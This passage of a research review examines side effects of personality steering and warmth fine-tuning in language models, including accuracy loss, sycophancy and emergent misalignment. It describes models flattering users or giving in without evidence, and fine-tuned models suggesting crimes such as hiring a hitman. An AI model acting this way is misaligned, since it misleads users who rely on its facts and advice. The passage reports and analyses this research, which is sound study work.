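The intended shifts mostly survived, but some weakened. The shift in openness shrank by 0.2 in both models, and the shift in neuroticism in the Mistral model, which was already small, shrank from 0.7 to 0.1. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, reported a substantial loss of effect under strict orthogonality. Fluency also fell. Answers steered towards openness had scored 5.0 for fluency with the original vectors in that earlier paper, and they scored about 4.4 with orthogonal vectors. For answers steered away from openness, the score fell from 3.8 to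 about 2.8. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that orthogonalising removes shared components that the model needs for fluent writing.

One of their methods reversed some effects. For example, steering Llama towards extraversion lowered its extraversion by 3.13. The method removes overlaps one vector at a time, and the researchers conclude that the traits lose their meaning because the result depends on the order. But at least one vector kept "−1.00" of its original signal, which apparently means it pointed in exactly the opposite direction. Standard software for this calculation can flip a vector's sign, and flipping it back would fix that part of the problem.

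### Why perpendicular vectors still interfere

Suppose that the extraversion vector is $(1, 0)$ and the agreeableness vector is $(0.6, 0.8)$. They overlap by 0.6, so we subtract that much of the extraversion vector from the agreeableness vector:

$$(0.6,\,0.8)-0.6\,(1,\,0)=(0,\,0.8).$$

Rescaling this to length 1 gives $(0, 1)$, which is perpendicular to $(1, 0)$. But the model's behaviour depends on how later layers respond to the edit, and the direction that affects a trait in those layers may differ from the trait's vector. Suppose that direction is $(1, 0.5)$ for extraversion and $(0.6, 0.8)$ for agreeableness. The effect of an edit on a trait is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the edit and that trait's direction in the later layers.

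| Added vector | Effect on extraversion | Effect on agreeableness |
|---|---|---|
| Original, $(0.6, 0.8)$ | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 | 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.0 |
| Orthogonal, $(0, 1)$ | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| No effect on extraversion, $(-0.45, 0.89)$ | 0 | 0.45 |

Orthogonalising halves the unwanted effect but removes a fifth of the wanted one. The vector in the last row is perpendicular to the direction in which later layers read extraversion, so it removes the unwanted effect completely. However, it loses more than half of the wanted effect, and the developer can find this vector only if she knows how those layers respond. In a real model, that response also varies with the text and the strength of the edit.

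This may be why orthogonal vectors made so little difference in Bhandari and colleagues' experiment, and the results for conscientiousness and extraversion hint at it. In the group's earlier paper, the vectors for these two traits were nearly perpendicular even before orthogonalising, with a cosine similarity of only 0.036 (zero means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction). In the later experiment, steering Llama towards conscientiousness with orthogonal vectors still lowered extraversion by 1.11.

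### A flaw in the vectors or a pattern in human writing

These traits, like warmth and agreement, may move together because the vectors are flawed, which better examples or a better method could fix. Or the model may have learned from human writing that the traits go together. In that case, the developer would have to choose between weakening the intended effect and accepting an unwanted one, as in the last row of the example.

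Feng and colleagues attribute the overlaps between their vectors to the models' training text. Their vectors for calm and dependable had a cosine similarity of 0.75, which they trace to the stereotype that calm people are reliable. But they found much smaller side effects than Bhandari and colleagues did. With Qwen2.5-7B already steered to be outgoing, increasing the strength of a compassion vector from −1 to 2 raised agreeableness from 85.3 to 98.4 out of 100, but extraversion only from 84.2 to 86.1. When they steered towards nervousness, the side effect on carelessness was 18 percent as large as the intended effect. They computed their vectors from answers to the same questions under opposite instructions, which may have kept unrelated differences out of the vectors. Extraversion was also already high in the compassion test, so it had less room to rise.

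Steering Qwen's personality also had side effects on safety. Steering it towards inventiveness raised the share of harmful requests that it answered unsafely from 25.3 to 29.8 percent, while steering it towards nervousness lowered the share to 21.1 percent.

If the coupling comes from human writing, it should resemble the way traits occur together in people. Psychologists have found that conscientious people tend to be agreeable and less neurotic, and that extraverts tend to be open. Blas and colleagues tested 13 models for this pattern, and the models followed it in 46 percent of cases. This is a closer resemblance than it sounds, because a case counted only if all its correlations (up to four) had the expected sign. Four random, independent signs would all match one time in sixteen.

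The matches were uneven, though. Agreeableness and conscientiousness moved together as expected in ten models, but conscientiousness and neuroticism moved in opposite directions as expected in only one. Bhandari and colleagues found a strong opposition between those last two traits in both of their models. Human writing alone would not explain why this pattern is so much clearer in one set of vectors than in the other.

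Traits can also move together without a steering vector, though how much they do depends heavily on the method. In *Memory Inception* (2026), prompting Llama 3.1 8B to be more open raised its openness by 0.6 points on a personality questionnaire, with a drift of 0.35 in the other traits. A steering vector raised openness by 0.3 with a drift of 0.05. The paper's own method, which edits the model's stored attention data, raised openness by 1.1 with a drift of 0.175.

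Hoppe and colleagues also found evidence against a fixed link between traits. They made a model both more extraverted and more neurotic, although the vectors for these traits usually point in partly opposite directions. This shows that a model can express two traits together even when their usual vectors partly oppose each other. It doesn't prove that each of the vectors they used changed only one trait, because several side effects could have cancelled out.

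The evidence so far suggests that human writing makes some combinations of traits easier to produce, and that how strongly the other traits move depends largely on the choice of vectors. Some of the apparent coupling may instead come from the judge, which might score a cheerful answer as open, agreeable and calm. Any large edit might also push the model away from its usual behaviour, whichever trait the vector represents. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes a possible example of this second effect, in which all five vectors, including those for persistence and judging risk, mainly made the model act more on its own and ask the user less often. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) compares side effects with those of random vectors of the same length, which would show whether such a change is specific to the trait.

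To separate the two explanations, researchers could start with examples in which agreeableness and extraversion vary independently, including kind introverts and rude extraverts. If an agreeableness vector computed from these examples no longer changed extraversion, the original examples caused the link. If it still did, they could train two small models from scratch, one on text where the traits usually occur together and one on text where they don't, and compute vectors for both in the same way. A stronger link in the first model would be direct evidence that the link comes from the training text.

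## Whether a warmer tone makes a model less accurate

For a health chatbot, the most dangerous side effect of a kinder tone would be a loss of accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues reported such a loss in *Nature* in April 2026, after training five language models to write more warmly. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) repeated the training without the warmth and found about as large a loss. They concluded in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that warmth was not the root cause.

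### Five models trained on warmer replies

Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection donated by ChatGPT users. They sampled equally from six kinds of request, including factual questions, requests for advice and requests that ChatGPT had refused. GPT-4o rewrote the replies in a warmer tone, and the researchers compared 50 of the rewrites with the originals to check that the content was the same. They then fine-tuned Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the warm replies.

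The researchers measured warmth with a program that checks whether a text is more likely to follow words such as "My friend said" than "The stranger said". The models' scores rose sharply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so they tested each model after two passes.

The tests used 500 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, 500 questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA, 500 medical exam questions from MedQA, and 125 prompts that check whether a model promotes conspiracy theories. The researchers reworded the medical questions so that a user seemed to be asking about a relative. The models gave free-form answers, which GPT-4o graded for correctness. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge.

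To combine these results, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, which models the probability $p$ of a wrong answer as

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=a_{\text{model}}+b_{\text{task}}+0.4266\,w.$$

Here $w$ is 1 for a warm model and 0 for an original one, while $a$ and $b$ allow for differences between models and tasks. Warm training therefore multiplies the odds of an error by $e^{0.4266}$, or about 1.53. For a model that originally got 20 percent of questions wrong, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.38, which corresponds to an error rate of 28 percent. On average, the error rate rose by 7.43 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of the task averages above and presumably comes from particular models and harder conditions.

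The researchers also added a sentence about the user to each question, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately." In other versions, the user suggested a wrong answer. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| What the user added | Extra errors by warm models (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| High or low stakes | 7.4 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
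| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11 |

The gap was 11 points when users expressed a false belief and 7.4 points when they expressed no belief, so only about a third of the 11 points depends on the false belief. The warm models were more sycophantic, but most of their extra errors did not come from agreeing with the user. A chatbot with this problem would be more likely to accept a user's suggestion of 6 grams of paracetamol, and also more likely to get the limit wrong when the user suggested nothing.

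### Ruling out other causes

Fine-tuning can damage a model in many ways, so Ibrahim and colleagues first checked whether the warm models had become less capable in general. Four of the five did about as well as before on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but the fifth, Llama-8b, lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their knowledge and safeguards seemed largely intact, although MMLU is a multiple-choice test and may miss problems that appear in written answers, as with steering vectors.

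The warm models also wrote shorter answers, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter answers were wrong more often. The error rate was 0.32 points higher for every 100 fewer characters. The 143-character difference should therefore account for about 0.46 points, and adjusting for length reduced the effect of warm training by about that much, from 7.43 to 6.99 points. But total length is an imperfect measure of how much a model explains. If 200 of the 734 characters express sympathy, only 534 are left for medical information, so a lack of explanation could matter more than this adjustment suggests.

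The most important control was to train Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations with cold replies, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 points below, depending on the condition. They made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79 percent of the comparisons. If the conversations or the training process had caused the warm models' extra errors, the cold models should have become less accurate too.

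This control has two weaknesses. Cold replies may differ from warm ones in ways other than warmth, as Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a concise reply usually gives the answer first, which could itself improve accuracy. Training the cold version of GPT-4o was also unstable, so the researchers had to make smaller adjustments than they did for the warm version and may have changed the model less. They trained the warm and cold versions of the other two models with identical settings.

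Finally, they gave the three original models the warmth instructions in a system prompt. The losses were smaller and less consistent than with training, but reached 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b when users stated false beliefs.

### Two possible mechanisms

The researchers suspect that fine-tuning amplifies a habit the models learned earlier, either from human writing or from raters who preferred warm replies to correct ones. The result for sadness fits the first explanation, because people soften hard truths most for those who are already suffering. The result for closeness fits it less well, because people also tell white lies to protect friendships, yet the gap did not change significantly when users expressed closeness to the model. Neither explanation easily accounts for the extra errors on trivia questions, where a wrong answer spares no one's feelings. Some of the loss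 may therefore have a different cause, and the reply by Shi and colleagues is strongest on this point.

Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that every way of making a model warm will have this effect. Commercial developers may use more sophisticated training, and real users may rarely combine a factual question with an emotional disclosure. But companion apps may train on more intimate conversations than those in the study, which could make the problem worse.

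### The same training without the warmth

Ibrahim and colleagues had trained models on warm and cold rewrites of ChatGPT's replies, but never on the originals. Shi and colleagues did, using three versions of 15,870 ShareGPT conversations. The first version kept the original replies, and the second made every reply warm using Ibrahim and colleagues' instructions. The third varied the tone, with direct replies to factual questions, firm corrections of mistakes, professional replies on subjects such as medicine and law, and warm replies on emotional topics. The researchers trained three models with about 8 billion parameters each and tested them on 11 benchmarks.

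The table shows how the scores changed, in points out of 100, after training on the original replies and after training on the warm ones. MASK measures honesty by comparing what a model writes under pressure with what it otherwise appears to believe. For example, a model would score badly if it normally called a conspiracy theory false but promoted it when asked to.

| Test | Llama: original replies | Llama: warm replies | Qwen: original replies | Qwen: warm replies | DeepSeek: original replies | DeepSeek: warm replies |
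|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| TruthfulQA | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| MedQA | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | −14 | +2 | +1 | −3 | −27 | −23 |
| MASK (honesty) | −16 | −8 | +32 | +34 | −26 | −11 |

The first three tests draw on question sets that Ibrahim and colleagues also used. Averaged over those tests and the three models, accuracy fell by 6.3 points after training on the original replies and by 5.9 points after training on the warm ones. The training therefore lowered accuracy about as much without the warm tone as with it. If only the warm models had been trained, their loss, which is close to the 7.4 points reported in *Nature*, would have looked like an effect of warmth.

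Shi and colleagues attribute the damage to distribution shift, a mismatch between what a model trains on and what the tests require. ShareGPT consists of long chats, while the tests are mostly single questions that need facts or reasoning. This explanation is plausible for the DeepSeek model, which normally reasons at length before answering. ShareGPT's replies contain no such reasoning, so training on them may have taught the model to skip it, which would explain its 27-point loss in mathematics.

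### Why the two studies disagree

Fine-tuning on ShareGPT conversations doesn't always damage a model, since Ibrahim and colleagues' cold models did not become less accurate. Model size could explain why their results differ from those of Shi and colleagues. The cold control used only the three largest of the five models, and the smallest of those, Qwen-32b, has four times as many parameters as the largest model that Shi and colleagues fine-tuned. In the *Nature* study, the only model that lost general knowledge was the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Fine-tuning on these old chats may therefore damage small models whatever the tone, while warmth may account for more of the damage in larger ones.

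Shi and colleagues also trained their models more heavily. They trained each model on about five times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues did, counting repeats (15,870 used once, compared with 1,617 used twice). Their learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, was twice the one Ibrahim and colleagues used for the open models. Heavier training can erase more of what a model learned earlier, so the original replies might have done less harm under Ibrahim and colleagues' training conditions.

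The original and warm replies also differed in more than warmth. ChatGPT wrote the originals in 2023 or earlier, and a language model then rewrote them to be warmer. The rewriting model may have corrected mistakes or improved the explanations, which could hide a loss of accuracy caused by warmth. Training models on neutral rewrites by the same language model would have removed this difference, but neither study did so.

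Several of the tests in the reply were also unlikely to detect harm from warmth. In Shi and colleagues' versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, the model only had to choose an option, whereas in the *Nature* study it had to write an answer. A model that writes "You're right, 6 grams is fine, you know your body best" might still choose "4 grams" from a list. Their sycophancy test used questions of opinion on politics, philosophy and language research. The original Llama already sided with the user on 96.3 percent of them, so warm training could hardly have raised that figure.

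The system prompt may also have hidden some of the effect. On ten of the 11 benchmarks, Llama's scores before fine-tuning match those it got with a prompt that forbids emotional language. This suggests Shi and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models with the same prompt, which would have suppressed some of the warmth they wanted to study. The prompt can't have removed all the warmth, because Llama's empathy score on CounselBench, a set of mental-health questions, rose from 3.47 to 4.28 out of 5 after training on warm ShareGPT replies.

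### Warmth by instruction alone

Shi and colleagues' prompting experiment is the best evidence that training doesn't explain all of the loss in accuracy. A system prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so it can't make the model forget anything. The researchers tried eight prompts on GPT-4o-mini and the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and the table compares three of them. The neutral prompt calls for accuracy without emotional language. The warm prompt uses Ibrahim and colleagues' instructions to write like a close, supportive friend. The guarded prompt calls for warmth only when the user is emotional or vulnerable, and forbids agreeing with a false claim to be supportive.

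| Model and prompt | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | MedQA | Medical reasoning | Mathematics | Empathy (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, neutral | 73.2 | 82.0 | 75.6 | 60.9 | 91.5 | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini, warm | 62.0 | 80.9 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 84.6 | 4.34 |
| GPT-4o-mini, guarded | 73.6 | 85.3 | 76.6 | 61.7 | 90.1 | 3.79 |
| Llama, neutral | 66.4 | 74.3 | 55.0 | 43.4 | 39.0 | 3.47 |
| Llama, warm | 69.2 | 57.9 | 42.6 | 21.7 | 64.6 | 4.67 |
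| Llama, guarded | 67.0 | 79.9 | 61.4 | 45.0 | 33.3 | 3.77 |

The warm prompt halved Llama's score on medical reasoning and lowered its scores on TruthfulQA by 16 points and on MedQA by 12. The guarded prompt is also detailed but improved all three scores, so prompt length alone was not the cause. GPT-4o-mini lost 11 points on TriviaQA, though some of this drop may come from wording, since that test accepts only answers that match the expected text.

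However, the warm prompt also raised Llama's mathematics score from 39.0 to 64.6. Shi and colleagues think the detailed instructions happened to help a weak model organise its reasoning. Their results support their conclusion that the effects of warmth depend on the model and the task. But a prompt alone can halve a medical score, so training can't be the only cause of the damage.

The guarded prompt avoided the losses on the factual and medical tests, but it made the models only slightly warmer than the neutral prompt did. This could still be a good compromise for the developer of a health chatbot, since most of the sympathy would go to the users who need it.

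### Training data closer to the tests

To test their explanation further, Shi and colleagues built 4,803 examples that resembled the benchmarks more closely, with questions on mathematics, logic, law, medicine, safety and mental health. GPT-4o answered every question twice, once warmly and once in a tone that suited the subject. The table shows the results of training on each set of answers.

| Model and training | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | MedQA | MASK (honesty) | Empathy (1 to 5) |
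|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 66 | 74 | 59 | 50 | 3.47 |
| Llama, all warm | 66 | 74 | 59 | 27 | 3.61 |
| Llama, varied tone | 67 | 71 | 55 | 42 | 3.57 |
| Qwen before training | 54 | 82 | 66 | 31 | 3.95 |
| Qwen, all warm | 51 | 80 | 68 | 22 | 3.56 |
| Qwen, varied tone | 57 | 78 | 64 | 51 | 3.69 |
| DeepSeek before training | 49 | 73 | 68 | 68 | 3.55 |
| DeepSeek, all warm | 49 | 73 | 66 | 55 | 3.64 |
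| DeepSeek, varied tone | 45 | 73 | 64 | 62 | 3.58 |

On the three factual tests, uniform warmth now lowered scores by only 0.6 points on average. The training set included questions from MedQA but none from TriviaQA or TruthfulQA, so training on test questions cannot fully explain the result. This is good evidence that a model can train only on warm answers and keep its factual knowledge.

The result is weaker evidence that the better match was the reason. The new set was less than a third the size of the ShareGPT one, and the models went through each set once, so they had much less training in which to forget anything. They also ended up less warm than after the ShareGPT training. The ShareGPT replies had raised Llama's empathy score by 0.81 and DeepSeek's by 0.94, but the new answers raised them by only 0.14 and 0.09, and Qwen's score fell. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the narrowness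 of the empathy test, and they trained their own evaluators. These evaluators and two language models rated the warm version highest in 17 of 18 comparisons. Even so, the gains were often small, so the experiment may not show how a larger change in warmth would affect accuracy.

Honesty is the exception, since uniform warmth lowered the MASK score in all three models. Llama's score fell from 50 to 27 with uniform warmth, compared with 42 when the tone varied. MASK has only 125 questions, but the 15-point gap between warm and varied training is about 19 questions, more than chance would usually produce. The score is volatile, though. Qwen's doubled after training on the original ShareGPT replies, with no change of tone.

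The varied answers may also differ from the warm ones in content, because GPT-4o wrote both sets from scratch with no control to keep the claims the same. If a user insisted that 6 grams was safe, a firm answer would probably contradict them, while a warm one might praise them for looking after themselves and never mention the limit. A model trained on warm answers like that would learn to avoid correcting users as well as to be kind. In that case, the loss of accuracy would come from the claims in the training answers, even though the request for warmth changed those claims.

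Shi and colleagues also placed emotional sentences before or after factual questions. The warm versions did not lose much more accuracy than the originals, whereas in the *Nature* study sadness made warm models especially unreliable. With four emotions combined, including sadness, the warm Llama lost 5 points on TriviaQA and the original lost 4. The largest loss was in the original Llama, whose medical reasoning score fell from 43 to 29, partly because it sometimes referred distressed users to crisis services instead of answering their medical questions.

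In a preliminary experiment, the researchers rewarded a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model directly for empathy. Its empathy score rose from 3.59 to 3.92, while its TriviaQA and MASK scores each fell by about 6 points and most other scores barely changed. The researchers ran this training once and didn't train a comparison model without the empathy reward, so the experiment can't show which part of the process caused the losses.

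The reply shows that fine-tuning a small model on old chats can reduce its factual accuracy as much without warmth as with it. Comparing a small model before and after warm training therefore can't identify the cause, which weakens the *Nature* results for Llama-8b in particular. The *Nature* study shows that larger models made more errors after training on warm replies than on cold replies to the same users. However, GPT-4o may have changed other things when it wrote the warm replies, so the study doesn't establish that the sympathy itself was responsible. The claim in Shi and colleagues' abstract that warmth "is not the root cause" is stronger than their prompting and honesty results support.

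If the effect depends on the training examples, it should be possible to write warm ones that do less harm. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, tried this for safety rather than accuracy. They found that training on replies rewritten with Ibrahim and colleagues' method made some small models easier to talk into answering harmful requests. They then also rewrote the users' messages to be disagreeable, and wrote replies that stayed warm while calming the situation. Models trained on these exchanges became warmer than the originals and harder to manipulate. Their general knowledge still declined modestly, so this doesn't show that the same approach would protect accuracy.

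### Agreeable characters

A chatbot can also become warmer by playing a kind character. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) gave 13 small open models 275 personas, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. Each model used a standard personality questionnaire to rate how agreeable each persona was. The researchers then presented the models with 4,950 opinions, each followed by a question such as "Don't you agree?", and counted how often the models agreed.

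In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable personas agreed with the user more often. The correlation reached 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B. The other four showed no such pattern, and in the largest, GPT-OSS 20B, more agreeable personas agreed less often (a correlation of −0.48). The smallest, Qwen 3 0.6B, agreed with everything regardless of persona.

However, most personas made the models less sycophantic than they were with no persona. Llama's agreement score, which counts a partial agreement as half, was 36 percent with no persona and averaged 5 percent across the personas. The effect size that Shah and colleagues report implies a difference of about 8 points between the more agreeable half of the personas and the less agreeable half, so having a persona mattered much more than which one it was. A developer who compared a kind nurse only with a grumpy one would conclude that kindness made the chatbot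 sycophantic, but both might agree less often than the chatbot with no persona.

The study's title mentions truth, but the researchers asked for opinions, and most of their questions have no correct answer. The study therefore shows how agreeableness affects agreement, but provides little evidence about whether an agreeable persona would get a fact wrong, such as a drug dose. The researchers also classified the answers by keyword, which could miss polite disagreement.

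### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the update was meant to improve the model's default personality, but the model's answers became "overly supportive but disingenuous". Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

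A fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new reward weakened the main one, which had limited sycophancy. This supports Ibrahim and colleagues' idea that people's ratings can teach a model to please them. But the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI thinks the changes acted together, so we can't tell from this episode what a warmer tone does by itself.

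OpenAI's usual checks did not catch the problem. The new version did well on automatic tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have stopped the release.

Later that year, OpenAI made a smaller change in response to complaints that GPT-5 was too formal. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*, the company added touches such as "Good question" and said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. That finding is compatible with the results in *Nature*, because adding a brief compliment is a much weaker change than training a model to write like a close friend.

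### Newer models and the opposite problem

All the models in these experiments are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026. The version of GPT-4o that Ibrahim and colleagues trained dates from August 2024, and most of the others are small enough to run on a single graphics card. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They measured whether a model could stick to the evidence and still respond to a user's feelings, but they did not train the models to be warmer or test their factual recall.

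In their test, another language model plays a user who sends five messages and adapts to each reply. In one scenario, an employee anxious about a performance review presses the assistant to justify manipulating test data. A judge scores sycophancy in 390 of these conversations and coldness in another 110. A reply counts as sycophantic if, for example, the assistant gives in without new evidence or offers undeserved praise, and as cold if the assistant ignores or distorts what the user has shared.

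With an ordinary system prompt, the models were sycophantic in 26 to 64 percent of conversations, and 94 percent of the failures came after the first reply. Single-question tests, like those in the *Nature* study, would miss most of these failures. A chatbot might correct the user who thinks 6 grams is fine, then give in when the user mentions a sleepless night and asks again.

The researchers then told the models to put accuracy first. Sycophancy fell sharply in all eight, but the models also became colder. GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy rate fell from 27.4 to 3.1 percent, while its coldness rate rose from 0.9 to 15.5 percent. Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy rate fell from 64.4 to 7.4 percent, while its coldness rate rose from 5.5 to 41.8 percent. The prompt had also asked for a neutral style, so some of the coldness came from following that instruction. But a three-sentence prompt about accuracy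 made three of four models colder, and one that explicitly allowed warmth still made two colder.

*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) found a similar link with steering vectors. Steering a model away from sycophancy unintentionally made it much less warm. Removing the overlap between the two vectors did not solve the problem, and the paper suggests that the model itself still represents high sycophancy and low warmth in overlapping ways.

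Pulipaka and colleagues mostly avoided this trade-off in their own test with another prompt, which kept the rules about evidence and asked the model to acknowledge what the user had shared. In the four models they tried, it cut sycophancy by roughly half or more, to 8.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 24.9 percent for Gemini, and at most two of the 110 conversations counted as cold. The strict accuracy prompt reduced sycophancy by 5 to 18 points more than the new prompt did. The researchers tuned the new prompt against the same scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

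Even without special prompts, models differed in how they combined warmth and honesty. Grok 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra were the least sycophantic, at 26.2 and 27.4 percent, but Grok was cold in 26.4 percent of the relevant conversations and GPT-6 Astra in only 0.9 percent. A model can therefore resist pressure about as well as its coldest competitor and still respond to the person applying it.

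## When what a model learns or discusses changes its character

Training a model to sound warmer can change the facts it gives, and what a model learns or discusses can also change its character. Training on bad advice about one subject can lead a model to give harmful advice about unrelated ones. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on bad advice about car maintenance, and it then suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money.

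### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Researchers first noticed the effect after training a model on computer code. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw, such as letting every user of a computer change a file. No answer mentioned the flaw. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time.

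The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight questions unrelated to code, and another model judged the answers. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or malicious answers 20 percent of the time, while the original never did. It suggested that a bored user look for expired medicines to feel woozy, and that someone tired of their husband consider a hitman. The rate was about 50 percent with GPT-4.1, and weaker models hardly showed the effect. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

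Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained to comply with harmful requests. The most informative control used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for the flaws, for example to teach a class. That model did not become broadly misaligned either, so the code alone can't explain the change. Betley and colleagues suspect that the difference lies in the intent that the answers imply.

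Training a model on number sequences can also have this effect. The researchers told GPT-4o to be evil, had it continue nearly 15,000 number sequences, and trained a fresh copy on the results, leaving out the instruction. The sequences often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, but no advice or opinions. The copy gave misaligned answers, most often when a question had the same layout as the training data. Copies trained on numbers from an ordinary GPT-4o showed almost no misalignment.

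### Characters the model already knows

Wang and colleagues studied GPT-4o's internals to find the cause. They wrote questions in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained versions of the model on correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, but none of the correct sets did.

Wang and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Of 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on wrong answers and steered the model with each. Strengthening the ten most effective features made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening them reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The strongest feature normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters,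 so they call it the toxic persona. Several of the others respond to sarcasm or satire.

One explanation is that the characters a model learns to imitate in pre-training include some who give terrible advice. Fine-tuning on wrong answers favours any change that makes those answers more likely. Strengthening one of these characters makes thousands of wrong answers more likely at once, and it also strengthens the character's other habits.

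This account fits how easily the researchers could reverse the damage. When they further trained the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code, its misalignment score fell to 0.1 percent. Training it on correct health advice instead reduced the score to 0.5 percent. The broad change of character was apparently easier to undo than the habit of writing insecure code that had caused it, because the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

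Using these features to change a model's tone can also change its factual accuracy. Strengthening the toxic persona led the model to recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, but strengthening one of the sarcasm features did reduce its accuracy. A developer who used that feature to give a chatbot a dry wit could therefore also make it more likely to get facts such as doses wrong.

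OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a feature that becomes less active after a model is trained on bad advice. It is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Strengthening it brought misalignment below 1 percent in every misaligned model tested, with less than 1 percent of answers incoherent. It also changed the tone of the answers, which another model described as "clear, neutral, practical advice" when the feature was stronger and "creative, abstract, and whimsical" when it was weaker. A developer trying to make a chatbot more whimsical could therefore unintentionally weaken a protection against misalignment.

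In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four smaller open models. Fine-tuning on bad advice made at most 35 percent of answers misaligned, but strengthening a single feature in Gemma 3 27B raised the figure to 62 percent. Strengthening features picked at random had almost no effect.

They also searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Training on these stories did not reliably bring out the bad character, but training on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. Vetter and colleagues conclude that the form of a response or a model's phrasing must matter too. Form seems a plausible reason, since a villainous answer in the assistant's own voice is much stronger evidence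 of the assistant's character than a story about a villain. But their experiment changed form and phrasing together, so it can't separate their effects.

### Old bird names

In a later experiment, as Anthropic describes it, Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then answered as though it were in the nineteenth century. For example, it said that the United States has 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889. The training examples differed from ordinary ones in style, since an old name and a modern one can refer to the same bird, but training on them changed the content of the model's answers.

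Political views can spread in a similar way. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat trained GPT-4.1 on left- or right-leaning answers about economics, and its views on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste shifted in the same direction. They report that 200 dry questions were enough to cause a shift, and that training on musical preferences, including a preference for country music, also affected the model's political views.

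Several models often share such links. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) describes many datasets that gave a small Qwen model an unexpected behaviour. When the researchers trained five other models on them, 72 percent of the datasets had the same effect in all five. For a behaviour associated with the nineteenth century, 85 percent did. Datasets transferred more often when independent checkers had correctly guessed their effects in a multiple-choice test (84 percent) than when nobody had (53 percent). This may be because the guessable effects depend on associations common in human writing, which all the models have learned.

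### A map of characters

A model's character can also change during a conversation, without any training. To measure this, Lu and colleagues first mapped the characters a model can play. They gave three open models five system prompts for each of 275 roles and asked 240 questions under every prompt, which produced 1,200 answers per role. They discarded answers that did not show the role and averaged the activations over the rest, which gave one list of numbers for each remaining role.

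Principal component analysis finds the direction along which such lists differ most, then the direction along which the remaining differences are largest, and so on. Suppose each list had only two entries, and the averages were $(-4, 1)$ for a ghost, $(-3, -1)$ for a bard, $(3, -1)$ for a consultant and $(4, 1)$ for a reviewer. The first entry has variance 12.5 and the second has variance 1, so the leading component is the first entry. If the model's ordinary answers average $(4, 0)$, they lie at one end of the leading component and in the middle of the second.

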